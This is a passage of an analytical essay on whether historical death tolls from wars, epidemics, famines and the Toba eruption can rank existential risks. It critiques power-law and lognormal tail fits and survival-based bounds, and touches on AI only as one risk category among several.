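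Steinhardt divides an event's total deaths by the population at its start, which makes long events hard to compare with short ones. The Mongol conquests lasted so long that most of the people alive when they began would have died anyway before they ended. The conquests killed more than twice as large a fraction of humanity as the Second World War, but they may have been much less intense at any one time. Steinhardt estimates that they killed at least 0.3% of humanity in a five-year period, compared with at least 3.3% for the war.

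### Disasters with several causes

Many of the worst events had more than one cause, so their classification is partly arbitrary. In the leading account of the Black Death, a changing climate drove rodents out of the mountains of Asia and into populated areas, where they spread the disease. In Europe, famines caused by a cooling climate had already weakened the population. In a rival theory, Mongol armies spread the plague by throwing infected corpses into besieged cities. The Black Death is classified as an epidemic, but war, famine and climate may all have contributed.

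On the longer list, Steinhardt counts the Taiping Rebellion as a war with 28 million deaths and again within the famine that killed 60 million, and acknowledges the double counting. Famine caused the unrest that led to the rebellion, and drought, famine and disease then caused many of the deaths during it. The European colonisation of the Americas, with 26 million deaths, counts as a war although most of the victims died of disease. The stricter list also has two epidemics in sixteenth-century Mexico that killed 15 million people, and the longer list probably counts some of those deaths twice. The Second Sino-Japanese War has a separate entry from the Second World War, although the two overlapped.

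These problems make the shares less precise, but they also show that the immediate cause is only part of how mass death happens. Political turmoil and changes in climate contributed to several of these disasters, though neither is a category in Steinhardt's data. Steinhardt concludes that people should work on the conditions that lead to catastrophes as well as on the immediate causes. Ord similarly argues for taking risk factors such as great-power war seriously.

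### The calm since about 1960

Mass death has become much rarer since the middle of the twentieth century. The longer list has nine famines that began between 1900 and 1950 but only one in the next fifty years, the Great Chinese Famine. Over the same periods, the number of major wars fell from five to one, the Korean War, while epidemics fell only from two to one. COVID-19 followed in 2019.

Steinhardt credits better food production and storage for the decline in famines, and thinks it may last. He attributes the decline in wars to American dominance, which he thinks may be ending. If he is right about both, famine will account for a smaller share of future catastrophes than of past ones, and war and disease will account for a larger share.

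Luck explains the recent calm less well at the lower threshold than at the higher one. No event has killed 1% of humanity within a decade since 1945, but if the chance of one were a constant 2% a year, a gap that long would have about a one in five chance. At the lower threshold, we would expect six or seven events since 1961 based on the rate since 1500, but the list has only HIV/AIDS and COVID-19. Steinhardt's tests found no clear change in the rate between 1500 and 1900, but the records are so patchy that the tests could easily have missed one.

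### Did a volcano nearly wipe out humanity?

Steinhardt also cites a 97% drop in the human population about 74,000 years ago, possibly caused by the eruption of the Toba volcano in Sumatra. Adding this event to the stricter list would raise natural disasters from nothing to 59% of the total fraction killed and lower epidemics to 29%. The population drop would also be by far the closest humanity has come to extinction.

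Several researchers proposed that dust and sulphur from the Toba eruption had caused a years-long volcanic winter that left only a few thousand people alive. The idea, which became popular in the 1990s, could explain why people today have surprisingly little genetic variety, which suggests that their ancestors were once few in number.

Recent climate evidence counts against this. Park, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, studied mud from Lake Chala, on the border of Kenya and Tanzania. A dark layer forms there in the wetter months and a light layer of microscopic algae in the cool, dry season. When the surface cools, the water mixes more deeply and brings up nutrients, so more algae grow and the light layer is thicker. Glass from Toba marks the layer that formed when the ash fell. The next light layer was thick, but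 conditions recovered within two years. Park and colleagues conclude that the area cooled by less than 1°C, and probably by no more than about 0.5°C. They think the eruption is unlikely to have significantly affected people in Africa, although places buried in ash, such as parts of India, may have suffered more.

Even in India, people seem to have survived the Toba eruption. Clarkson, Harris and colleagues (2020) report in *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago* that people lived in the region both before and after the eruption.

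The genetic evidence doesn't look like the result of a single worldwide crash either. *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population* uses whole genomes to estimate past effective population sizes, meaning the number of breeding people who would produce the genetic variety we see. All four populations studied shrank between about 120,000 and 30,000 years ago, but by very different amounts. The Khoisan of southern Africa fell to 74% of their earlier peak and the Yoruba of West Africa to 31%, while Europeans and Asians fell to 9% and 8%. Small groups leaving Africa would explain the larger declines in Europeans and Asians. The method blurs sudden changes over long periods, so it can't rule out a short crash, but a global catastrophe that killed 97% of people should have produced more similar declines in all four populations.

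Some researchers still take the older theory seriously. *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* finds a gap in the archaeological record of south-east Arabia between 80,000 and 60,000 years ago, and suggests that Toba may have helped wipe out the people there. But a 20,000-year gap is too long to show that one eruption caused their disappearance. *Marine records reveal multiple phases of Toba’s last volcanic activity* argues that Toba's main active phase probably consisted of six eruptions over about 10,000 years. It accepts that a human bottleneck is possible but describes the effect on the global climate as "hotly debated".

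Toba may have killed off some local populations, but the case that it nearly drove humans extinct is now weak. If the historical shares included a 97% loss from Toba, that one doubtful figure would outweigh everything else.

### What drives other species extinct

Many other species have gone extinct, so Steinhardt uses them as a second reference class. In the fossil record, a species has on average about a one in a million chance of going extinct each year. He warns that this rate is rough, because some species are more likely than others to leave fossils and a species can disappear from the record by evolving into another one.

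Steinhardt concentrates on two recent waves of extinction. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, 34% of mammal species died out, compared with about 4% expected at the background rate. (He says "all mammals", but the figure matches his table of species heavier than 10 kilograms.) Losses were lowest in sub-Saharan Africa, at 5%, and highest in Australasia, at 67%. African mammals, unlike Australian ones, had evolved alongside humans and had time to develop defences. Steinhardt follows a review by Paul Koch and Anthony Barnosky, who concluded that humans were the main cause in many places and that a changing climate affected when and where species died out.

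Humans also caused most of the second wave, which is still going on. Using data on endangered species, Steinhardt attributes about 360 cases to habitat destruction, 250 to invasive species and diseases, 130 to hunting and fishing, and 40 to climate change, pollution and natural disasters. The effective number of causes is therefore 2.9. But if we classified the same cases by who was responsible, most would share one cause, because people clear the land, hunt, and often introduce the invasive species. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* notes that our lineage probably also drove some other human-like species extinct.

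Most predators and diseases never wipe out a species. Prey evolve better defences as predators get better at hunting, and when prey become scarce, predators starve and the prey recover. A predator is therefore most dangerous if its prey have never met anything like it and it can live on other food while it hunts the last of them. Human hunters met both conditions in much of the world. A disease likewise tends to die out once its hosts become scarce, unless it can survive for a long time outside a host or persist in another species that it doesn't kill.

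Steinhardt combines these findings with the human record and argues that a cause of global catastrophe must either start out large or have a way to become large. Major volcanic eruptions and changes in climate start out large. Diseases and invasive species reach a large scale by copying themselves, and armies and hunters do so by coordinating. He therefore worries most about new technologies that share these properties. Engineered pathogens copy themselves, and nuclear weapons increase the damage that coordinated groups can do. AI systems can be copied, can adapt quickly and might coordinate better than people do. He expects AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years.

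The properties are a reasonable guide to where to look, but they don't support a number like 10 points. Steinhardt found them by examining causes that did great harm, so we don't know how often things with the same properties turn out to be harmless. He acknowledges that most predators and pathogens never drive anything extinct. A virus that copies itself in its victims is also very different from a computer program that someone copies to another machine.

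### None was existential, and none came directly from new technology

None of the 85 events was an existential catastrophe. Almost three quarters of humanity survived the Black Death, the worst of them, and the world population later grew far beyond its earlier level. For some peoples, such as those who died out during the colonisation of the Americas, the loss was permanent, but it was not worldwide. The shares therefore show which causes have killed many people, but the record does not establish that any cause can kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

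New technology is also missing as a direct cause, because technological disasters killed too few people to make either list. It still contributed to some of the listed events. European ships carried smallpox to Mexico, and industrial weapons made the world wars deadlier, but these events are listed by their immediate causes, as an epidemic and two wars.

Steinhardt takes this as evidence against expecting disaster from a technology merely because it is new, since people have invented many technologies and none has directly killed 1% of humanity within a decade. He thinks it should also lower our estimate of the risk from AI, but by less, because few earlier inventions could copy themselves, adapt and coordinate.

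## From the size of past wars and epidemics to the chance of extinction

None of the events on Steinhardt's lists came close to killing everyone, so counting them doesn't show how often a war or an epidemic would cause extinction. Several researchers have tried to estimate this by fitting a curve to the death tolls of the largest events and extending it to a toll equal to the world population. For war, this method has given annual probabilities of extinction from zero to 15.7%.

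### Extending a tail beyond the data

The first step is to choose a threshold, u, and ignore every event below it. Small events are often missing from the records, and they may follow a different pattern from large ones. The second step is to estimate the tail exponent, a, from the events that remain. For a power law, the usual formula is

1/a = the average of ln(x/u)

where x is an event's death toll and ln is the natural logarithm. If three wars killed 2, 5 and 20 times as many people as the threshold, the three logarithms average 1.77, so a is about 0.57.

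The last step is to extrapolate. The chance that an event above the threshold u kills at least N people is (u/N)^a, and multiplying this by the number of events above u per year gives an annual probability. Steinhardt's 1/r rule comes from a fit of this kind, with a = 1.

The result is very sensitive to the exponent a because N is far above the threshold. A population of 8 billion is 800,000 times a threshold of 10,000 deaths. If a is 0.5, about 1 in 900 events above the threshold would kill everyone. If a is 1, 1 in 800,000 would, and if a is 2, 1 in 640 billion would. With 20 events and an estimate of 0.6, the standard error is about 0.13, and values of a one standard error either side of the estimate give chances from 1 in 560 to 1 in 22,000. A higher threshold bases the fit on events closer in size to extinction but leaves fewer events to estimate from.

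All of this assumes that the curve keeps the same shape between the largest event on record and the death of everyone, a range that contains no data.

### A power law that stops at the world population

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) studies 565 conflicts from the last 2,000 years that each killed more than 3,000 people. It scales each death toll to the world population of 2015, so the 13 million deaths it lists for the An Lushan Rebellion become about 390 million. It then fits a generalised Pareto distribution, which approximates the tails of many distributions above a high threshold. If the shape parameter, ξ, is positive, the tail becomes a power law with exponent 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and if ξ is negative, the distribution has a maximum value.

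For scaled tolls above 145,000, the estimate of ξ is about 1.59, which makes the tail exponent 0.63. With that exponent, conflicts ten times as large are only 4.3 times as rare, so each tenfold range of tolls adds 2.3 times as much to the average toll as the range below it. The average would be infinite if tolls had no upper limit, but a war can't kill more people than there are.

Cirillo and Taleb dealt with this by stretching the scale. If H is the world population, L is the minimum toll and y is the actual toll, they replaced y with

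z = L − H ln((H − y)/(H − L))

This hardly changes small tolls, so a toll of 1% of humanity becomes 1.005%. But 50% becomes 69%, 90% becomes 230%, 99% becomes 461%, and 100% becomes infinite. The stretched tolls have no upper limit, so one can fit an ordinary power-law tail to them and convert the results back to real deaths. The average is then finite. For conflicts above the threshold, it is 36.9 million deaths, about twice the recorded average of 17.7 million. Cirillo and Taleb call the higher figure the shadow mean because it allows for enormous wars that could happen but haven't.

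The shadow mean depends partly on the limit, H. Raising H from 7.2 billion to 9 billion people increases the shadow mean to 40.4 million, even with the same data on past wars.

The transformation also relies on an assumption about tolls near the limit that the data can't test. The deadliest conflict on the list, relative to population, is China's Three Kingdoms period, which is supposed to have killed 38 million people, or 19% of humanity. Even there, the transformation raises the toll by only about a tenth. Cirillo and Taleb reported averages rather than extinction probabilities, but their fitted parameters imply that about 1 in 1,400 conflicts above the threshold would kill at least 99% of humanity, and 1 in 2,900 would leave fewer than about 7,000 survivors. The chance of killing everyone is zero, but only because the formula moves that toll to infinity. A different transformation near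 the limit could fit the same 565 conflicts equally well and give quite different probabilities.

To check whether bad records might have misled them, Cirillo and Taleb removed up to a tenth of the large conflicts at random and repeated this 100,000 times. The exponent stayed below 1 in more than 99% of the trials, which is good evidence that a few wrong death tolls don't explain the heavy tail. The check doesn't test whether one curve can describe both Roman and modern wars. Cirillo and Taleb point out that a war in ancient Italy could not have affected people in Australia. The upper limit on deaths in such a war was the number of people its armies and their consequences could reach, which was far below the population of the world.

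### From Braumoeller's power law to a probability of zero

In his book *Only the Dead*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a power law to battle deaths. By his figures, which Vasco Grilo quotes, a war has a 1 in 200 chance of becoming at least twice as deadly as the Second World War. If a war breaks out every two years, that would happen about once in 400 years. By the same figures, a war has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people.

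Stephen Clare, a researcher who writes on great-power conflict, used this work to estimate the chance of an extinction-level war this century. He gave 35% weight to the hypothesis that wars will keep breaking out every two years, and 65% to a more peaceful one in which they break out every five years and each is half as likely to cause extinction. His estimate was just under 1% between 2023 and 2099, or about 0.0124% a year.

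Grilo suspected that the power law had inflated this estimate. He took annual combatant deaths from 1816 to 2014 as a fraction of the world population, kept the worst tenth of the years, and fitted all 111 types of distribution in a standard software library. In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, he later did the same with a catalogue of conflicts from 1400 to 2000 that includes civilian deaths. The table gives the annual probability of extinction from each analysis.

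| Fit | Wars, 1816–2014 | Conflicts, 1400–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.0122% | 0 |
| Generalised Pareto | 0 | 0.035% |
| Median of the distributions | 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ (best 100) | 0 (all) |
| Upper end of the range | 15.7% | 4.9% (95th percentile) |

Some of the zeros are exact, because some distributions have a maximum below 100%, while other zeros may be numbers too small for the computer to record. The power law almost exactly reproduces Clare's estimate on the first data set but gives zero on the second, and the generalised Pareto does the reverse.

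How well the distributions fit does not settle which one to use. Grilo found 102 that each explained at least 99.7% of the variation in the first data set, and their estimates covered the whole range from zero to 15.7%. Aaron Clauset, who has spent 20 years on such problems, told him that this measure of fit is a poor guide for heavy-tailed data. Clauset and colleagues had applied better tests to war deaths, and they also found no reason to prefer a power law to the alternatives.

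Grilo uses the median because a few distributions that give high probabilities would dominate an average. In the first analysis, the average across 33 distributions was about 1 in 9 trillion, and adding a 34th raised it to 1 in 155,000. He thinks a single model shouldn't have that much influence. But the median depends on how many of the distributions in the library happen to have thin tails or upper limits, and the programmers who assembled the library weren't thinking about war. If they had included more heavy-tailed distributions, the median probability of human extinction would be higher.

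#### Where the tail bends

Grilo puts more weight on a second method, which fits power laws to smaller and smaller groups of the worst years. In the data from 1400 to 2000, a power law fitted to nearly half the years gives roughly Clare's estimate. Fitting only the years in which conflict killed at least 0.1% of humanity gives a chance of extinction of about 0.001%, and fitting only the worst 32 years gives 9 × 10⁻¹², or about 1 in 110 billion. The tail gets much steeper above 0.1% of humanity killed, which *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* attributes to deaths being limited by the size of the population.

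This explanation is hard to accept. The population cap means the curve must bend somewhere before 100%, but it doesn't explain why the bend would come at 0.1%, a thousand times lower.

The tail may be steep partly because the data divide wars into years. The worst years all fall in the first half of the seventeenth century, and Grilo traces them to the Thirty Years' War. That war ran from 1618 to 1648, which is 31 calendar years, so it may supply nearly all of the 32 points. Deaths in the worst 30 or so years also range only from about 0.6% to 1% of humanity, and points that close together produce a steep tail. They look like 30 separate catastrophes that all stopped short of 1%, but they may be one long catastrophe. Clare objected to the first analysis on the more general ground that years of the same war are not independent draws.

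Even the choice of that war depends on a guess. The catalogue misses many early conflicts, so Grilo asked its compiler, Peter Brecke, what fraction of deaths it had captured. Brecke suggested 3% to 5% in 1400, rising to 90% by 1900, figures he called "not much better than a wild-assed guess". Grilo used them to scale up the early tolls. Without this correction, the worst years are those of the two world wars.

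Clauset also advised caution because the largest events are few and vary a lot by chance, so data from a true power law will often seem to bend downwards at the end. Grilo accepted this but still counts the bend as some evidence of a thinner tail. That is fair, but it is far from enough evidence to support an estimate of 1 in 110 billion.

Clare agreed that his own estimate had been too high and that he should have allowed for models with thinner tails, but he thought Grilo had overcorrected. Grilo's preferred figure from the first analysis, 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, amounts to one extinction in about 15 trillion years of wars like those on record. Clare did not find this credible in a world with 12,000 nuclear warheads. He also argued that the Second World War was much larger than earlier wars because globalisation and new technologies, such as machine guns and bombs, had changed how large wars could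 get, and that the possible size of wars has changed again since. Grilo replied that his number is only a starting point, to be adjusted for weapons and other specifics, although he thinks it would take extraordinary evidence to raise it far. He added that weapons improved enormously after 1400, but the fraction of humanity killed in conflicts showed no clear trend.

That last point is his best, but it concerns wars fought mostly with weapons that could not have killed everyone. Clauset said of the whole exercise that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science". In his own published model of wars between states, the largest war he considered was one with a billion battle deaths, which he estimated had a 50% chance of occurring within 1,339 years.

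### Epidemics: a power law or a lognormal?

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) applied their method for wars to 72 epidemics between 429 BC and 2020, each with at least 1,000 deaths. They set the threshold at about 200,000 deaths, which left 25 epidemics. The tail exponent was 0.62, so the average toll would again be infinite if tolls had no upper limit. With the world population as the limit, they estimated an average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, compared with 13.9 million from the recorded tolls. They concluded that epidemics are "extremely fat-tailed", meaning that the tail follows a power law.

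Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, found that a lognormal fits the same list at least as well as a power law. A lognormal starting at 1,000 deaths passes a test of fit on all 72 epidemics. A power law passes the same test only if the fit starts at about 33,000 deaths, which excludes 29 of the epidemics.

The largest epidemics can appear to follow a power law even when the true distribution is lognormal. Corral showed this by generating artificial epidemics from a lognormal and running the same test on them as on the real data. The artificial data also appeared to have a power-law tail, which contained 23 events on average and from 3 to 68 in individual runs. The lognormal's failure to fit the 21 largest real epidemics significantly better than the power law is therefore not strong evidence for a power-law tail.

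The fitted exponent also changes with the threshold, though in a true power law it should stay roughly constant. In the epidemic data, it rises from 0.34 at a threshold of 33,000 deaths to 0.45 at about 360,000, and passes 1 at the highest thresholds. Corral shows that a lognormal distribution would produce almost exactly this increase.

The next table shows the chance, calculated from these fits, that an epidemic on the list would have killed 7.7 billion people. The third row comes from applying the usual formula to the five deadliest epidemics.

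| Fit | Epidemics used | Exponent | Chance of 7.7 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law above 33,100 deaths | 43 | 0.34 | 1 in 120 |
| Power law above 364,000 deaths | 21 | 0.45 | 1 in 300 |
| Power law from 18.5 million deaths | 5 | 1.03 | 1 in 7,200 |
| Lognormal above 1,000 deaths | 72 | – | 1 in 2,700 |

Moving the threshold changes the estimated chance of extinction by a factor of 60, even with the same type of curve. The lognormal's estimate falls between those of the power laws, so choosing a lognormal doesn't always lower the estimate.

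None of the four answers is a believable estimate, partly because the list has large gaps. The only epidemic it contains between 737 and 1485 is the Black Death. In a single book, Corral found ten Spanish epidemics that the list omits, each with more than 10,000 deaths. Cirillo and Taleb had tested their result by removing up to seven epidemics at random and by changing every toll by up to 20%, but as Corral points out, neither test can correct for a list that overrepresents the largest disasters.

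#### What the choice does to the average

The two distributions differ most in the average death toll they predict. When Corral wrote, COVID-19 had killed about a million people, and he asked how many deaths to expect in total from an epidemic that had already killed that many. The 18 epidemics on the list with at least a million deaths killed an average of 21 million people each. The lognormal predicts an average of 109 million. The power law predicts an infinite average, or, if the population is set as a limit, a finite one that depends on how the curve approaches that limit.

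COVID-19 went on to kill more than 25 million people by Ord's figure, close to the plain historical average. This doesn't count against the lognormal, because most of its outcomes fall far below its average of 109 million, which a few enormous ones pull up. We can't test such an average with one epidemic, or even with 18. Corral called the calculation a mathematical exercise and sensibly concluded that a lognormal tail is no reason to relax about epidemics.

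Corral noted in his first reply that a lognormal's average is always finite. Someone using averages to decide how much to spend on preventing epidemics would therefore get a usable number from the lognormal but not from the pure power law. However, the data on the 72 epidemics give little reason to choose one distribution over the other.

### Terrorism: several models, a shorter extrapolation

Such fits have also been applied to terrorism, where the question was closer to the data. In *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were surprising given the rest of the record. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next deadliest event in the data.

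They had 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. They removed the 2001 attacks, then drew a random sample of the same size from the remainder, allowing repeats. For each sample they chose the threshold and exponent again and calculated the probability of at least one attack as deadly as the one removed. Repeating this many times shows how much this probability depends on which attacks happened to occur.

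Clauset and Woodard compared a power law, a lognormal and a stretched exponential, whose tail is thinner than a power law's. The power law had a tail exponent of about 1.4 for attacks with at least ten deaths, but the data were insufficient to distinguish it from the other two models. They therefore reported each model's result separately instead of averaging them, because an average can hide how uncertain the shape of the tail is. Overall, they put the chance of at least one attack that large over the period at between 11% and 35%.

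A range of 11% to 35% shows that such an attack was not a freak event, whichever curve is right. The curves agree this closely because the attack killed only about six times as many people as the next largest one. An attack that killed 8 billion people would kill about 16 million times as many as that next largest attack. Extending the power law that far gives a probability of about 3 in 10 trillion for each attack with at least ten deaths, and changing the exponent by its error margin of 0.1 multiplies or divides that probability by eight. Using either of the other two curves would change it much more.

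### Dragon kings

Every extrapolation so far assumes that the mechanism behind the smaller events also produces the largest. A dragon king, a term popularised by the physicist Didier Sornette, is an extreme event produced by a mechanism that is absent from the smaller ones. The terrorist attacks of September 2001 were much deadlier than any before them, but Clauset and Woodard's results don't require a separate mechanism to explain them.

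Corral uses a simple model of epidemics to show how a different mechanism could take over. Suppose each infected person infects R others on average. If R is below 1, outbreaks die out, and large death tolls become exponentially rare. If R is exactly 1, the tolls follow a power law with an exponent of 0.5. If R is above 1, an outbreak either dies out early by chance or keeps growing until it runs out of people to infect. Corral suggests that R may stay near 1 in real epidemics. As deaths mount, people take measures that push R down towards 1, and this could produce a power law.

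If that is right, the recorded tail partly measures how well people have controlled epidemics. A pathogen they couldn't control, perhaps because someone had designed it to spread before causing symptoms, would belong to the third case. Its death toll would be unrelated to the exponent fitted to plague and cholera. Researchers could not learn how likely such a pathogen was from another thousand years of records on ordinary epidemics.

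War could have dragon kings too. Suppose the fit to the worst 32 years is right that ordinary wars have a 1 in 110 billion chance of causing extinction each year. If there is also a 1 in 10 million chance each year that a war leads someone to release a pathogen that kills everyone, the total risk is about 1 in 10 million, and the fitted tail contributes less than a ten-thousandth of it. Improving the fit would then do little to improve the estimate of the total.

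New mechanisms can also make the largest events rarer than a fit suggests. Fighting a war takes soldiers, supplies and governments that can give orders. If these always collapse before half of humanity is dead, war alone can't cause extinction, even if its death tolls follow a power law exactly up to that point. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* mentions dragon kings as a reason why a power law's tail might be too thin, but replies that the unseen part of the tail might just as well be steeper. Both are possible, but that doesn't make the power law a good compromise, because the two errors needn't be of similar size. An unexpected mechanism can raise a probability of 1 in 110 billion by far more than 1 in 110 billion, which is the most that any barrier can lower it.

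Judging whether such a mechanism exists requires studying pathogens, weapons and the behaviour of governments, because death tolls from before a weapon existed can't establish what it can do.

### Why the fits can't rank threats

War and epidemics have the longest records of mass death, so they should be the easiest threats to rank using fitted tails. The 72 epidemics span about 2,450 years. The annual probability of extinction from an epidemic is 0.025% under the power law that starts at 33,100 deaths and 0.0011% under the lognormal. For war, we can use either Clare's estimate or Grilo's preferred figure from his first analysis.

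| War | Epidemics | War's share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Clare, 0.0124% a year | Power law, 0.025% a year | 33% |
| Clare, 0.0124% a year | Lognormal, 0.0011% a year | 92% |
| Grilo, 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year | Either | Effectively 0% |

Depending on the fits, war accounts for a third of the combined risk from war and epidemics, nearly all of it, or none. These differences come from the tail models and from how each author prepared and combined the data, and we can't tell from the records which model and data treatment to use. Using the same type of curve for both threats wouldn't solve the problem, because their tails might be of different types. There are no comparable death tolls to fit for AI and engineered pandemics, which account for most of the risk in Ord's table.

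Heavy tails in both records also don't suggest that one of the threats dominates. How severity is distributed within each threat is separate from how risk is divided between threats, as Cirillo and Taleb's results illustrate. Their exponents are almost identical, at 0.63 for wars and 0.62 for epidemics. Their fitted curves, with the world population as the limit, imply that about 1 in 1,400 wars and 1 in 780 epidemics above the thresholds would kill at least 99% of humanity. Most of the expected deaths from each threat would come from a few enormous disasters, but if the two kinds of event were equally common, wars would account for 35% of the risk of such a near-total loss and epidemics for 65%.

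## What survival and a handful of events can show

Fitted tails can't rank the threats, but humanity has survived all of them so far, which is strong evidence against a very high total risk. If the total risk had been 10% a year since 1945, the chance of surviving the 81 years to 2026 would have been about 1 in 5,000. Survival is much weaker evidence about how the total risk is divided among threats, and often it is no evidence at all.

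### Equal totals predict equal survival

Suppose each threat causes existential catastrophes at a constant rate, μ. The chance that it causes none in t years is e^(−μt). If the threats are independent, we multiply these chances to get the probability that nothing happens at all:

e^(−μ₁t) × e^(−μ₂t) × … × e^(−μₙt) = e^(−(μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μₙ)t)

The right-hand side depends only on the sum of the rates. A total of 0.1% a year could come from ten threats at 0.01% each, or from one threat at 0.08% and nine that together add 0.02%. Either way, the chance of surviving 81 years is 92%.

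By Bayes' theorem, evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under each. The probability of no catastrophe is one minus the probability of at least one, so if the total risk is the same whether it is concentrated or evenly spread, survival is equally likely in both cases and the ratio is exactly 1. Someone who thought concentration twice as likely as an even spread before looking at the record of survival should still think so afterwards, even if the record were a million years longer. This result doesn't require constant rates or independent threats.

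The 81 years of survival favour a single threat with a rate of 1% a year over ten threats with that rate each, by about 1,500 to 1. This is evidence for a lower total rate, not for concentration, because the preference disappears if the single threat's rate is 10%.

### Older threats have tighter bounds

Our survival is evidence about which threats make up the total risk, because some threats have existed much longer than others. Suppose the total existential risk today is 0.1% a year. If it all came from natural threats that have always existed, the chance of *Homo sapiens* lasting 200,000 years would be effectively zero. The chance of surviving until now would be 92% if the risk all came from a weapon invented in 1945.

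We can bound the risk from one threat, or from a group of them, by finding the rate that would have given us only a 5% chance of surviving this long. Setting the survival probability e^(−μt) equal to 0.05 gives μ = 3.0/t, so doubling the length of the record halves the bound.

| What people have survived | Years | Bound per year | Bound per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural threats, counting the whole genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 0.00015% | 0.015% |
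| Natural threats, if *Homo sapiens* is 300,000 years old | 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.10% |
| Natural threats, if *Homo sapiens* is 200,000 years old | 200,000 | 0.0015% | 0.15% |
| Nuclear weapons | 81 | 3.6% | 97.5% |
| A technology in use for five years | 5 | 45% | over 99.9% |
| A technology that nobody has built | 0 | none | none |

These are 95% bounds, meaning that if the true risk were higher, the chance of surviving this long would have been less than 5%. They do not mean that the true risk has a 95% probability of being lower, because that probability also depends on what we believed beforehand.

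Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall use a slightly different test in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, comparing each possible rate with a very low one, 1 in 100 million a year. Surviving for 200,000 years is about a tenth as likely at a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year as at the low rate, and a millionth as likely at 1 in 14,000. These rates are about 0.1% and 0.7% a century, either side of the 0.15% in the table. Using the two-million-year record of the genus *Homo* lowers the 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 870,000, or about 0.01% a century, which is close to Ord's estimate for natural risks. But some human species, such as the Neanderthals, died out in that time, so the longer record bounds the chance of losing every human species, not a particular one.

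Other evidence fits these bounds. The median human-like species lasted about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps. Geologists count 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years.

The bounds apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or become smaller. If modern life has made a natural threat worse, the old record still gives a starting point. Anyone who puts the chance that a natural disease causes extinction at more than 1 in 1,000 a year must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the danger by at least 14, or by at least 870 if the tightest bound is right. *Extinction of the human species* cites Baum's caution that the bound ignores how natural threats might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation. The long record also can't bound the risk of a permanent collapse of civilisation, because hunter-gatherers had no civilisation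 to lose. If we count only the 5,000 years or so since the first cities, the same formula allows a risk of about 6% a century.

### Room for danger is not evidence of danger

For nuclear weapons, the bound is nearly useless. Surviving the 81 years since 1945 is compatible, at the usual 5% significance level, with a 97.5% chance of existential catastrophe per century. The bound also applies only to the average risk since 1945, and the risk today could be higher.

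Survival is also weak evidence about which modern threat carries most of the risk. Ord's total of 1 in 6 per century is about 0.18% a year. If nuclear weapons had carried all of that since 1945, the chance of surviving to the present would be 86%. If a ten-year-old technology had carried all of it, the chance would be 98%. Survival is therefore 1.14 times as likely under the second hypothesis, but only because the newer technology has had less time to kill us. The ratio would be the same for any ten-year-old technology, whatever it does.

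In *Is transformative AI the biggest existential risk?*, Eevee🔹 (2022) asked for arguments that AI is more dangerous than every other threat. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that he had no strong view about which threat was largest, because he had thought little about the others. But he pointed out that we can roughly bound many risks, such as nuclear war, because they haven't happened yet, whereas we can't do this for artificial general intelligence because it doesn't exist. He said that anyone who already puts the risk from AI above 50% could use those bounds to argue that it exceeds most other risks.

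This works well for asteroids and volcanoes. It doesn't work for nuclear war if the only evidence is that no existential catastrophe has happened. At a risk of 50% a century, the 81 years would have had a 57% chance of passing safely, so surviving them is no reason to think the nuclear risk is lower than that. We get a more useful bound from the fact that there has been no nuclear exchange of any size, which puts the rate of nuclear wars at no more than 3.6% a year. If 2% of them would be existential, as Ord supposes for an all-out war, the risk is at most about 7% a century. Most of the improvement comes from the 2%, which is a judgement about nuclear war rather than an inference from survival.

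Shah's argument also assumes a high estimate of AI risk but can't justify it, because the lack of a bound is equally compatible with a risk of 50% and a risk of one in a billion.

### What three events would show

A record that contains some catastrophes can distinguish an even spread of risk from a concentrated one. Suppose we had records of three existential catastrophes, perhaps from other civilisations, each drawn independently from the same ten threats. One hypothesis is that every threat has 10% of the risk. The other is that one threat, we don't know which, has 80% and the other nine share the remaining 20% equally.

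| The three events | Probability if risk is even | Probability if one threat has 80% | Which hypothesis gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from different threats | 72% | 9.1% | Even spread, by 8 to 1 |
| Two from one threat, one from another | 27% | 39.7% | Concentration, by 1.5 to 1 |
| All from the same threat | 1% | 51.2% | Concentration, by 51 to 1 |

If the risk is spread evenly over ten threats, the second event has a 9 in 10 chance of coming from a different threat than the first, and the third then has an 8 in 10 chance of differing from both, so the chance that all three differ is 72%. If one threat carries 80% of the risk, the chance that all three events come from it is 0.8³, or 51.2%. The chance that all three come from the same smaller threat is negligible.

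So a very short record could be informative, but three events from one threat would support concentration in that particular threat. Suppose someone had predicted that AI holds 80% of the risk, and all three catastrophes turned out to be engineered pandemics. That outcome would be 91 times as likely if risk were spread evenly as it would be if the prediction were right. The three events would therefore be strong evidence that risk is concentrated, but also strong evidence against the prediction that it is concentrated in AI.

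### Disasters and near misses are different draws

We don't have three existential catastrophes to count, so it is tempting to put lesser disasters in their place. The calculation then needs an extra assumption. A threat's existential risk is the product of two quantities:

p = r × c

Here r is how often a threat causes a disaster, and c is the chance that such a disaster becomes existential. We can estimate r by counting disasters. The counts give the right shares of existential risk only if c is the same for every threat, and nobody has a good reason to think it is.

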